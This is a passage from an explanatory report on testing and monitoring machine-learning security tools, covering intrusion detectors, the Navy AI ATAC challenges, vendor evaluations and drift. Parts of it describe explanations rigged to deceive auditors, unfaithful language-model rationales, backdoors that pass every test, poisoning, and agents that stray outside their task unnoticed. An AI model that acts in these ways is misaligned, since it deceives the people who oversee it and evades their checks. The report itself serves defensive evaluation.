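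| Training data | F1 on campus traffic | F1 on cloud traffic | Feature at the top of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 | Time to live |
| More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 | Server's initial window size |
| Slower attack, more varied normal traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 | Average size of data segments sent |

The scores on campus went down as the models improved, so a buyer who compared only the vendor's own test results would have picked the worst version. Collecting extra traffic without using the explanations did not solve the problem either, as no model then scored above 0.82 on the cloud data. Deleting time to live from the original data gave scores between 0.55 and 0.87, depending on the model.

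LIME and SHAP also ranked time to live first in all 100 of the connections the team examined. But a high rank does not by itself prove that a feature is a shortcut, and people had to inspect the campus network to learn why time to live worked so well there. Beltiukov and colleagues found no obvious shortcut in the final models but do not claim that none remains. When they switched to a different password-guessing program, the average score fell to about 0.85, and they had to retrain the models with examples from both programs.

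Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found shortcuts by examining the data directly and retraining models with different sets of features. They used a public dataset of 3.6 million connections from a network of internet-connected devices. Its makers had recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so the date of a connection revealed what kind of traffic it was. Including timestamps raised the average of one model's F1 scores for attacks and normal traffic from 92.6% to 99.3%. The model, which was built from many decision trees, also improved its recall for attacks that intercept traffic on the local network from 36% to 99.5%. These gains would not carry over to traffic from another day.

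The same dataset also shows that a model can have a high overall score and still miss every attack of one type. In DNS beaconing, malware sends short messages to its controller disguised as ordinary look-ups of internet addresses. Three of the four models detected 28% of these messages when they had every feature except the timestamps. When Roy and Minu left only measurements of traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing, none of the four models detected any, but three still had overall scores of almost 93%.

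Roy and Minu conclude that the models had caught the 28% by memorising the attacker's address, since one machine launched nearly all the attacks. This is plausible, but they removed port numbers and protocol details along with the address, and their reported beaconing results don't separate the effects. Their finding about timestamps is firmer, at least for the tree-based models. Either way, an administrator should ask for recall on each type of attack.

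### What analysts say and do

An analyst may have only minutes for an alert, far less than the days an engineer can spend investigating a shortcut that a model has learned. Researchers have seldom tested whether explanations help analysts in so little time. Nadeem and colleagues classified 75 studies, of which 58% aimed to assist a model's users, but they found user studies in only 14% of cases.

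The studies of practitioners are small. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists two that predate the use of language models in this work. Oesch and colleagues studied six analysts in one organisation in 2020, and Mink and colleagues studied 18 practitioners from several organisations in 2023. A study of six colleagues may uncover real problems with a tool, but it cannot show how common those problems are elsewhere. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people in Mink's study preferred machine-learning tools that complement their existing rules and give enough context to verify an alert. That context would probably include facts such as who owns the computer and what it normally does, which a list of weights doesn't supply.

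Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, for an average of 79 minutes each. The group included seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers and three red-team members, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, and most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The practitioners expected to adopt the models anyway because of competitive pressure.

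The practitioners in this study worried more about missed attacks than about false alarms, which have long been the usual complaint in security operations centres. They expected missed attacks to result from over-reliance, which means trusting a tool more than its performance justifies. An analyst who stops checking the alerts that a model has dismissed will not notice when it dismisses a real intrusion. The interviewers asked everyone to discuss five listed risks, including over-reliance, so the study cannot show how many people would have raised it unprompted. It also recorded practitioners' fears but did not count missed attacks.

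People's opinions can change once they use a tool. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022) evaluated software that coordinates and automates responses to alerts. In a survey before the trial, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature, but after using the products, they worried about having too much of it.

Interviews cannot show whether explanations improve analysts' decisions or only their confidence, and the experimental evidence is limited. Hahn and colleagues cite a report by Nyre-Yu and colleagues on an explanation tool in actual use. Analysts made little use of the tool, and it did not make them more accurate.

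*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with an assistant that suggests which information to look at when checking an alert. The assistant shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack and leaves the verdict to the user. In an experiment with 13 people, who worked both with and without the assistant, it improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. But none of them was a professional analyst, and the assistant combined explanations with advice on where to look, so the advice alone might account for the whole improvement.

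Singh and colleagues left out a recommended verdict because earlier research had found that recommendations with explanations can speed up decisions but encourage over-reliance. Delaying the recommendation can reduce over-reliance, although experienced analysts may then rely on the tool too little. A more informative experiment would give professional analysts the same alerts with and without explanations, include alerts that the tool gets wrong, and record the analysts' accuracy and confidence. If explanations made analysts more confident in the tool's wrong answers, an administrator would do better to switch the explanations off.

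### Explanations that mislead

Critics object that an explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that when features are correlated, an explanation can match every output of a model and still use entirely different features. Suppose all the campus machines producing normal traffic had also run the same operating system. A tree that split on the operating system could then have matched the detector just as well as one that split on time to live, and nobody reading it would have suspected the network's layout. High fidelity on one set of data therefore does not prove that an explanation identifies the features the model uses.

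In another *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) compared nine explanation methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found large disagreements about which features mattered. Methods that trace an output back through the layers of a neural network identified the relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did. But those methods need access to the inside of the model, so a customer who can only query the tool has to use the less accurate ones.

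A dishonest vendor could exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. The altered copies of data that these methods create may not look like real traffic, so a tool could in principle recognise them and base its answers on harmless-looking features. Explanations can also help attackers. Bhusal and colleagues warn that an adversary can use them to reconstruct large parts of a dataset, and Nadeem and colleagues point out that an attacker can use them to look for a model's weaknesses. Because explanations disclose this kind of information, administrators should limit who sees them.

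An explanation of a detector's decisions may be too unreliable to accept as proof, but it can still suggest what to test. If a decision tree suggests that a detector relies on time to live, an engineer can take recordings of normal connections, change only that value and run them through the detector again. If the verdicts change, the fault is real, even if the tree was unreliable. Changing one feature at a time also breaks the correlations that can make a misleading explanation look correct.

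An explanation that names only sensible features gives an engineer nothing to investigate, and a vendor could design its explanations to name only those. Explanations are therefore much more useful for finding faults than for reassuring an analyst that a particular alert is right. Their value also depends on having someone with the time and skill to run follow-up tests.

### Rationales from language models

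Agents built on language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of weights. But a language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. If it has already given a verdict, it may produce plausible reasons that played no part in it. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the verdict, but they may leave out other things that also influenced it. SHAP at least calculates its weights from changes in the output of the model it is explaining.

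An agent might report that it isolated a desktop computer because of an upload to an unfamiliar server. The server may have been unfamiliar, but the agent might have isolated the computer even if the upload had gone to a familiar one. Reading the rationale more carefully would not settle this, but an engineer could repeat the case with a familiar server and see whether the agent acts differently.

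A rationale can also misstate the facts of a case, an error that analysts can catch more easily. Hahn and colleagues cite experiments by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote without help often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts worked on with the model could be more readable and consistent, and take less effort.

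One university's security operations centre has tried to make such checking easy. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built an agent to investigate alerts. The agent looked up internet addresses, searched logs, identified the computer involved and drafted a report, but it could not change anything on the network. It laid out its evidence as an analyst working by hand would, and later versions added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts could therefore check the facts without relying on the agent's account of its reasoning.

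In the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use the agent. They reused its output in more than 90% of the cases in which they ran it. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, though this relies on their own estimates of how long manual work took. Banstola and colleagues attribute the high rate of use mainly to how easily analysts could verify the output.

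But a high rate of reuse does not show that the agent's reports were accurate. Most alerts at the centre were harmless, so an agent that called everything harmless would usually have been right, and an analyst who accepted its reports without checking would seldom have noticed a problem. The 90% figure could reflect careful checking or the over-reliance that Thurner's practitioners feared. To find out which, someone would have to add known attacks to the queue, with reports that wrongly dismissed them, and count how many the analysts caught.

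## Testing a tool the buyer cannot inspect

A buyer who has a working copy of a tool and permission to test it can run it on cases with known answers and count its mistakes, even without seeing inside it.

The US Navy has done this in three prize competitions, the Artificial Intelligence Applications to Autonomous Cybersecurity (AI ATAC) challenges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the tests. The first challenge opened in July 2019 and covered endpoint detectors.

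### Eight malware detectors and 100,000 files

*AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. For each file, the test software started a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Windows and one detector, so that one infection could not affect the next result. It copied the file onto the machine and waited about 90 seconds, which gave the detector time to judge the file before it was opened. It then opened or ran the file, waited about as long again for the detector to react to the file's behaviour, and shut the machine down.

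Half of the 100,000 files were malicious. Testing eight detectors on every file required 800,000 trials, which would have taken about four and a half years if run one after another. The team ran about 2,000 at a time and needed about 15 hours per detector.

Four of the detectors were machine-learning products that vendors entered for the prize. Two signature-based products, which look for files already known to be malicious, served as baselines. For comparison, the team also tested a network detector, which runs files in a virtual environment before classifying them, and a security company's machine-learning algorithm, which classifies any file it receives.

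Most of the malicious files came from a public archive, so vendors could have trained on them. The team therefore added about 1,000 malicious programs that no vendor had seen. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers blocked internet access and allowed no updates after the submission date. Otherwise a detector could have sent the unseen programs to its vendor.

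The table gives recall as a percentage. "Programs" are Windows executable files.

| Detector | All malware | Public programs | Zero-day programs | PDF files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 45 | 81 | 46 | 0 |
| Tool 2 | 47 | 88 | 40 | 0 |
| Tool 3 | 51 | 60 | 38 | 60 |
| Tool 4 | 46 | 71 | 28 | 34 |
| Signature baseline 1 | 49 | 68 | 4 | 0 |
| Signature baseline 2 | 65 | 77 | 4 | 92 |
| Network detector | 79 | 91 | 59 | 96 |
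| Algorithm | 60 | 94 | 60 | 95 |

Precision was about 99% or higher for all eight detectors. Bridges and colleagues summarize recall as about 50% for every detector except the network one, but those seven ranged from 45% to 65%.

The signature products did about as well as the machine-learning detectors on public programs, but they found only 4% of the new programs, while the machine-learning detectors found between 28% and 60%. This supports the main selling point of machine learning in malware detection. Even so, the best machine-learning detector missed 40% of the new programs, and 23% got past all eight detectors.

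Tools 1 and 2 detected no malicious PDFs. A buyer who tested only programs would have preferred both of them to Tool 3, which had the highest overall recall of the four entrants because it could handle more file types.

AV-TEST, a commercial tester, had reported much better results. In April 2022, it put the industry average for detecting zero-day malware at 99.8% and gave 17 of 20 products full marks for protection. The other three got 5.5 out of 6.

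Some of the difference probably comes from Oak Ridge's conditions. The detectors had no internet access, so they couldn't use their vendors' servers. The team made little effort to check that the malware ran as intended, so some of it may have given the detectors no behaviour to observe. Nobody verified the labels on the archive's files either, so a detector that correctly ignored a harmless file labelled malicious would have been marked as missing malware. But a test in which nearly every product gets full marks doesn't help a buyer much in choosing between them. Testing without internet access is also closer to the conditions an administrator faces on a ship with a poor connection.

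The laboratory had found similar weaknesses in a smaller test of four commercial products. *Beyond the Hype* (Bridges, Oesch and colleagues, 2020) used 3,536 files, of which 2,554 were malicious. The products detected 34% to 55% of the malicious files, and nearly all the files they flagged were malicious. None detected any of the polyglots, which are files that work as more than one file type. Pairing a detector on the computer with one on the network raised the detection rate to about 60%, but adding a fourth detector helped little, and all four together still missed 37% of the malware.

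### Pricing a missed attack

The Navy needed a single number to rank the entrants, so the Oak Ridge team simulated what each endpoint detector would cost in its first year on one computer. The estimate included set-up, computing resources, analysts' time and damage from attacks.

The team priced each alert at $35.05, which covers half an hour of an analyst's time and a small fee for storing the data. If the alert is correct, two hours of incident response add $140. Damage from a malicious file follows an S-shaped curve. It stays close to zero until the file runs, grows fastest one minute later and levels off at $1,000. A file that the detector catches before it runs costs almost nothing, because the team assumed that the software would quarantine it without an analyst's help.

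The annual cost is then

$$C = S + N\big[\,p\,m + (1-p)\,b\,\big],$$

where *S* is the cost of set-up and computing, *N* is the number of files the computer meets in a year, *p* is the malicious share, and *m* and *b* are the average costs per malicious and per harmless file. The team set *N* at 50,000 after staff at a security operations centre pulled a year of logs from about 30 computers. It took *p* from earlier research as 1.16%, which makes 580 malicious files a year.

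The second signature baseline cost $206,263 in total, with *m* at $353.25 and *b* at less than a cent. Tool 3 was the cheapest machine-learning product at $291,279. The other signature baseline was the most expensive of the six tools at $357,422, apparently because it examined files only once they ran.

These totals assume that a missed zero-day does no more damage than any other missed file. Suppose that six of the year's 580 malicious files are zero-days. At the recall rates in the table, the second signature baseline would miss 5.74 of them on average and Tool 3 would miss 3.71. If each missed zero-day costs *X* dollars instead of $1,000, the two products cost the same when

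$$206{,}263 + 5.74\,(X-1{,}000) = 291{,}279 + 3.71\,(X-1{,}000),$$

which gives an *X* of about $43,000.

| Damage from one missed zero-day | Signature baseline 2 | Tool 3 | Cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $206,000 | $291,000 | Signature |
| $20,000 | $315,000 | $362,000 | Signature |
| $60,000 | $545,000 | $510,000 | Machine learning |

This shortcut raises only the cost of outright misses. The full simulation also penalises late detection, and there the machine-learning products begin to overtake both baselines at about $35,500. The number of zero-days matters just as much. With 60 a year instead of six, the crossover under the shortcut is only about $5,000.

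The same test results can favour either product, depending on two numbers the buyer has to guess. An office that mainly expects ordinary crime might reasonably choose the signature product, but a headquarters that expects custom malware from a foreign intelligence service probably should not.

The dollar totals are not believable as forecasts. On the 10,000-computer network that the team assumed when dividing up equipment costs, the total for even the cheapest product would exceed $2 billion a year. Bridges and colleagues concede that their totals seem high. They describe the model as a worst case because it treats every computer's malware as new to the whole network, whereas a modern product that has recognised a file once can block it everywhere. The model also leaves out the work of tuning a product over time, which could be considerable.

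### Finding intruders and automating the response

The second challenge tested tools that watch network traffic for an intruder's campaign, from the first probing of the network to the theft of data. Nichols and colleagues gave about a dozen tools the same traffic, which combined staged attacks with real background traffic from more than 1,000 users. Most of the tools first needed several weeks to learn what was normal.

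To avoid giving the attacks away by accident, the organisers built about 400 machines whose simulated users logged in, exchanged mail and visited common websites, and scattered the machines' addresses among the real ones. Otherwise a tool could have learned a shortcut, as the campus detectors did with time to live.

The U.S. Navy announced in December 2020 that FireEye had won the $500,000 prize. The score was again an estimated annual cost, based on how much of each campaign a tool detected, how quickly, and with how many false alerts. The announcement gives none of the underlying figures, so an administrator can learn that FireEye's product beat its competitors but not how many attacks it missed.

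The third challenge required people to use the tools. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* reports on six commercial products that gather information about an alert, run playbooks and fill in the ticket that records an investigation. The 24 participants, 21 of them from four Navy security operations centres, worked through realistic cases with and without the products.

None of the six products slowed the investigations, and checking a suspicious file, which had taken about 15 minutes, became almost instantaneous. But the tickets were less accurate with each product than without one. Some products filled in a field for one case and left it empty for the next. The researchers had limited time to configure the products and thought more tuning could fix many of these faults.

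Participants tended to perform slightly worse with the products they liked better. The clear favourite had poor ticket completion and middling speed, while the fastest product got only average ratings. A purchasing office that relies on demonstrations and user feedback could easily choose the wrong product.

Oak Ridge also cut the products off from the internet. One completed its playbook and warned the user which queries had failed. Three started but stalled, one of them without an error message, and a cloud-based product could not start. The sixth completed its playbook but gave an incorrect result. That may be the worst outcome for a deployed unit, because an analyst who sees a finished playbook has no obvious reason to doubt it.

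Splunk won the $750,000 prize, according to the U.S. Navy. The judges added up scores for ranking alerts, taking in data, running playbooks, automating tickets and sharing work between centres.

### How good scores mislead

The near-perfect precision in the first challenge depended on the equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. Tool 1 had a precision of 99.1%, which together with its recall implies that it flagged about 0.39% of the harmless files. On a computer that encounters 580 malicious and 49,420 harmless files in a year, it would raise about 260 true alerts and 193 false ones, so its precision would be 57%. Tool 3's precision in the test was less than one percentage point higher than Tool 1's, but it flagged far fewer harmless files, so its precision on the same computer would fall only to about 90%.

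If a vendor trained a detector in 2026 and a buyer tests it on malware that has been public since 2024, the vendor may have trained on the same files, in which case the test measures memorization as much as detection. Tool 2's recall fell from 88% on public programs to 40% on new ones. Since about 98% of the malware in the first challenge was public, the overall figures are weak evidence of how well the tools detect new threats. A buyer can avoid this problem by testing with files that appeared after the vendor's last update, or with files made for the test. Custom-made malware, however, may be easier or harder to detect than what a real attacker would write.

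A test network may also differ from the buyer's, which is why the campus detectors failed on cloud traffic. Tests on working networks reduce this problem. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) describes simulated attacks on real companies' systems in the first half of 2026. The figures come from Picus, which has a commercial interest in attack simulation. Defences blocked 69% of the attackers' actions on average, but only 37% of those by a simulated intruder already inside.

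The 37% combines very different results. The defences blocked 85–90% of attempts to run code or move to another machine, but only about 10% of attempts to map the network. Results for Mimikatz, a common tool for stealing passwords, varied even more. The defences blocked 94% of its attempts to take passwords from the part of Windows memory that attackers usually target, but only 3% of its attempts to read them from the registry, a database of the computer's settings. A buyer who tested only the first method would have concluded that the network was safe from Mimikatz.

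The US Army has claimed a success rate of 87% in 2025 and about 90% in 2026 for Panoptic Junction, an AI system that monitors its networks. An undefined success rate could be recall, which would leave the number of false alerts unknown, or precision, which would leave the number of missed attacks unknown. It could also be the share of all events judged correctly. In that case 90% would be very poor, because if one event in a million is malicious, a monitor that never raised an alert would be right 99.9999% of the time.

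The improvement from 87% to 90% is also hard to interpret without the number of cases. With 100 cases in each year, a three-point difference could easily be luck. It would take roughly 870 cases a year for that difference to reach the usual 95% standard of statistical significance, and the cases would have to be equally difficult in both years.

A perfect score is also weak evidence if it comes from only a few attempts. Ghiringhelli (2025) reports that the Navy held another prize test at its National Cyber Range Complex in June 2025, with five companies and three government entries. The winner, Acalvio, which uses decoys to expose intruders, now advertises a "100% true-positive rate" against the Navy's red team. If the red team had made ten attempts and the product had caught them all, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. If it had caught all of 300 attempts, the upper limit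 would be about 1%.

### MITRE's evaluations and the vendors who left

Vendors submitted the products in the first Navy challenge before March 2020. The results are still useful for learning what kinds of mistakes detectors make and how a good test works, but they are too old to guide a purchase in 2026. A buyer today would probably look first at the evaluations that MITRE has run since 2018.

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* explains how MITRE tests security products. MITRE imitates the documented methods of a real group of attackers, one step at a time, and records whether each product reported each step and in how much detail. It publishes the raw results without scores or rankings. When a vendor advertises "100 percent detection", someone other than MITRE calculated that percentage, usually the vendor.

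Vendors learn months ahead which group MITRE will imitate, and they can adjust their products before and even during the test, although MITRE marks any detection that depended on a change. Such a detection shows that the vendor can make the product find an attack the vendor already knows about. This result is of little use to a buyer unless its staff could make similar adjustments.

The way detections are counted has also caused confusion. In 2021 a single step could produce several detections, so a vendor that divided detections by steps could get a detection rate above 100%. MITRE has changed its measures several times since then, and results from different years are not comparable. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) also criticizes MITRE for reporting detection of single steps, when a defender has to follow the whole attack. Twenty separate alerts may be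 less useful to an analyst than five that the product has linked.

The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's evaluations fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

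SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to put its product and engineering work first, and Palo Alto Networks also cited engineering and testing priorities. Palo Alto Networks had claimed 100% detection in the previous two rounds, so fear of a bad result is not an obvious explanation. But a vendor that already advertises a perfect score has nothing to gain from another round and could lose the claim. A Forrester analyst quoted in SecurityWeek thinks vendors claiming 100% are probably showing only the results that suit them, using settings no real customer would use, or treating the exercise as a contest.

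Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it would join this year's round of MITRE's evaluations. But Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British tester SE Labs, as MITRE's evaluations face changes. In early 2022, about ten products scored above 99% in most of SE Labs' endpoint tests, so buyers should check whether PIVOT separates good products from mediocre ones any better.

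AV-Comparatives, an Austrian tester, put 14 products through 50 multi-stage attacks this year. Its *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of them reached the 92% required for its top certification, but does not name the other three. For a separate detection test, AV-Comparatives (2026) lists the nine products it certified and does not name those that failed. That test also includes harmless administrative work to measure how many false alarms a product raises, which a buyer can't learn from a list of detected attacks. One of the nine is a Kaspersky product, which American buyers cannot legally buy.

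Keeping failures private presumably makes vendors more willing to enter, but a buyer who doesn't find a product on the list cannot tell whether it failed or never took part.

### Anonymity, cost and expiry

The Navy's results have a similar gap because vendors took part on condition that the researchers would not reveal how each product performed. The licences for the earlier four-product study imposed the same condition. The U.S. Navy's *NAVWAR Enterprise Announces Winners of Artificial Intelligence Prize Challenge* (2020) names FireEye as the winner of the first challenge and Elastic as the runner-up, but the published tables identify products only by labels such as "Tool 1". The winner may have been Tool 3, the cheapest entrant, but Bridges and colleagues do not confirm this. An administrator outside the Navy therefore has no way to identify and avoid the products that cannot detect a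 malicious PDF.

It isn't clear how many products took part in the first challenge. Nichols and colleagues mention more than a dozen submissions, while Bridges and colleagues describe four entrants. If the Navy received more products than the published results cover, the four may not be typical.

Testing on this scale is expensive, though perhaps less than one might expect. The three challenges paid $1.4 million in prizes. The first ran on 16 large servers and took about three weeks, after a long period of development. The laboratory has published the basic software for running the trials, which should save other organisations some of the development work. They would still need to collect and label the files, set up each product properly and keep live malware from escaping.

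A buyer with a smaller budget could still estimate recall to within about three percentage points by testing a thousand malicious files, assuming that they resemble the ones the buyer will face. False alarms are much harder to measure. If a detector examines *n* harmless items without a false alarm, the buyer can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Even a flawless result on the Navy's 50,000 harmless files would leave open a rate as high as 6 in 100,000. The network in the first section's example would need a rate of one in a million for half of its alerts to be right, and confirming that rate would require testing about 3 million harmless items without a false alarm.

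The easiest place to find that many harmless items is the buyer's own network. Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021), in *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, recommend a trial there after the laboratory test and before general use. They would place protected computers next to honeypots, decoy machines with no defences, and compare what happens to each, much as doctors compare a vaccine with a placebo. They had not yet run such a trial. Undefended machines on a military network would need careful isolation. Real attacks may also be too rare to produce a clear result, but Begoli and colleagues suggest using a red team to speed up the trial.

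No amount of vetting can cover every possible attack, because nobody has a complete list of them. A model with the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed would pass every test.

Like an examiner's report, a test result applies to only one version of a product. The organisers of the first challenge had to freeze the detectors to test them fairly, but a customer who froze a detector for long would miss the vendor's improvements. Bridges and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues, who followed about 70 commercial detection engines for more than a year and found that their verdicts on the same files fluctuated from day to day. A buyer who keeps the test files can run them again after an update. However, if the tool sent copies of those files to its vendor during the first test, a better score may only mean that the vendor has added them to its training data.

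## Recognising that a tool has gone wrong

A detector can change after the buyer has tested it, and so can the network around it. An administrator can call the result misbehaviour only if somebody has written down what the tool should do. The statement for an endpoint detector might require it to:

- detect at least half of the malicious programs in an agreed set of test files
- raise no more than 20 false alerts a day per thousand computers
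- leave certain files alone, such as the software that runs a ship's engines
- change version only after the vendor has given notice

Without such a statement, the vendor can describe a fall in recall from 50% to 40% as normal variation. The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) requires monitoring of AI systems unless an official formally accepts the risk of going without it. Under the guide, teams should also decide before a tool enters service what would make them retrain it. But the guide leaves performance thresholds to the department's AI office and the owners of each system, so in practice the administrator may have to write them.

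### Six kinds of misbehaviour

| Kind | What happens | Sign an administrator could see | Case in which nothing visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The tool makes mistakes at its usual rate | False alerts | A missed attack |
| Drift | Accuracy falls because the data no longer resemble the training data | More false alerts, or more inputs unlike the training data | New malware that looks harmless to the tool |
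| Poisoning | Somebody tampers with the data the tool learns from | Different verdicts on old test files after retraining | A backdoor that responds only to the attacker's files |
| Evasion | An attacker alters a malicious file or action so that the tool accepts it | Another layer of defence catches what the tool passed | No other layer catches it either |
| Unannounced change | The vendor replaces or adjusts the model | A new hash, or different answers to the same inputs | A change that affects only inputs nobody tests |
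| Agent outside its task | The agent does something its instructions do not cover | An unexpected entry in the logs of a system it touched | The agent uses a permitted action for the wrong purpose |

An administrator's own configuration mistake can produce most of the same signs, so it's worth ruling out first. Some failures are obvious, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024.

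*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) separates three causes of drift: changes in what files look like, in how common malware is, and in which features indicate malware. If attacks become half as common, precision falls by roughly half even though the tool works as before. If a new family of malware matches harmless software in every feature the tool measures, the tool will miss it however well the vendor trained it. Because it is hard to tell how much each cause contributes, security researchers usually call all of them concept drift.

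Poisoning is one of the main worries of DISA's Brian Hermann, according to MeriTalk. He also wants tools that learn from the department's own data, but an intruder on the network could then influence what those tools learn. A tool can also corrupt its own training without an attacker. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that retrains on its own classifications. Its performance held steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as it retrained on its own errors.

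Someone with access to a language model can also change its behaviour without retraining it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with altered standing instructions. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A classifier that is easy to fool can still do well on ordinary tests. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a classifier was right on 92% of ordinary inputs but only 19% of inputs altered to fool it. Training it on altered data raised its accuracy on altered inputs to 29% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones to 82%. An administrator who tested only ordinary inputs would have missed the original classifier's weakness and thought the retrained one was worse.

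An agent that strays from its task may leave few traces. If it changes a firewall rule while investigating an alert, the firewall's log should record the change. But if it reads the mail of someone unconnected to the alert, nothing on the network changes, and the log entry looks the same as one for a legitimate look-up.

### Missed attacks and late labels

Analysts can often identify a false alert within hours, but a missed attack produces no alert for them to examine. This is the central difficulty in monitoring a detector, and checking a random sample of events does not solve it.

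Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 samples a day. In the first section's example, the tool missed 15 attacks among 1.5 billion events. Analysts who checked 80 random events a day would need about 3,400 years, on average, to find one of them. Even among alerts, real attacks can be rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Analysts who checked 80 random alerts a day there would find one such alert about every four months, on average.

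Evidence of attacks that the tool missed may take months to surface, for example when a partner reports stolen data. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in June and the tool detects 60. If 10 of the 40 missed attacks have come to light by July, the tool appears to have detected 60 of 70 attacks, a recall of 86%. If 30 have come to light by December, its recall appears to be 67%. The true figure is 60%. Recent months therefore tend to look better than older ones, and an administrator should compare months at the same age, such as six months after each one ended.

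A second detector can reveal some of what the first one missed, but different products often miss the same things. In the Navy's first challenge, 23% of the new malicious programs got past all eight detectors. Based on the detectors' recall figures, only about 2% would have done so if their misses had been independent.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test avoids the labelling problem because the administrator already has the labels.

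1. Collect malicious and harmless cases whose correct answers are certain. Run them where the tool cannot send copies to its vendor.
2. Run the current version twice. Any verdicts that differ between the two runs show how much the tool varies without an update.
3. After each update, run the cases again under the same conditions and list every verdict that has changed.
4. Compare the results with the written statement, separately for each type of file. Otherwise good results on programs could hide a total failure on PDFs.

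The harmless cases should include software the unit cannot do without, because a new false alarm about that software could do more damage than a missed virus. Administrators should also repeat the test after changing their own systems. The DoD guide calls for teams to retest a model after fixing weaknesses in its underlying software, in case the fix has affected the model.

The number of cases needed depends on how small a change matters. Suppose an update reduces recall from 50% to 40%, and the administrator wants an 80% chance of noticing (the test's power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random sample of malicious files, the number of files per version is roughly

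$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.5(1-0.5)+0.4(1-0.4)]}{(0.5-0.4)^2}\approx 384.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 390. Detecting a five-point fall instead of a ten-point one would take about four times as many files.

Running both versions on the *same* files permits a paired test, which usually needs far fewer files than a test on two independent samples. The paired test counts only the verdicts that changed, because files that both versions detect or both miss don't show which is better. Suppose the old version detects 100 of 200 files and the new one detects 80, because it misses 24 that the old one caught and catches 4 that the old one missed. If the update had made no overall difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 5,600 tries. Treating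 the same results as two independent samples gives a probability of about 1 in 23, which barely passes the 5% level.

If the new version loses 12% of the files and gains 2%, about 110 files are enough for 80% power. This reduction in sample size disappears if the two versions' verdicts are unrelated, which is unlikely for successive versions of one product.

An administrator who tests a tool every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the tool never changes, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test on fresh files before removing the tool. Some fresh files are also necessary because attackers change their malware, and a detector may keep a perfect score on malware from 2024 while missing most of this month's.

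### Running two versions side by side

A test set cannot reproduce everything on a working network. An administrator can find some of the problems it misses by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks. Both receive a copy of the same traffic, but only the old version can raise alerts or take action. Software records the verdicts of both versions, and analysts examine the cases where they differ.

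Checking the cases where the old and new versions disagree can show that an update has made a tool worse, even when nobody knows the total number of attacks. Suppose analysts find 15 real attacks among the disagreements, of which the old version caught 12 and the new one caught 3. As in the paired test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time if the two versions were equally good. The analysts should not know which version raised which alert, since they may trust the familiar one more.

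Running the old and new versions of a model side by side doesn't reveal attacks that both miss, and it uses about twice the computing power. It is impossible if the vendor runs the model on its own servers and has already retired the old version. The administrator can then compare the new version only with the old version's stored verdicts, and only while someone still has the original inputs.

### Alert rates and analysts' overrides

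Counting alerts is easy, and a sudden jump or a complete stop deserves attention. But the total is a poor measure of recall when nearly all the alerts are false. If recall fell from 99% to 50% in the first section's example, the tool would raise only 735 fewer alerts a day out of about 1.5 million, and ordinary daily variation would easily hide that drop.

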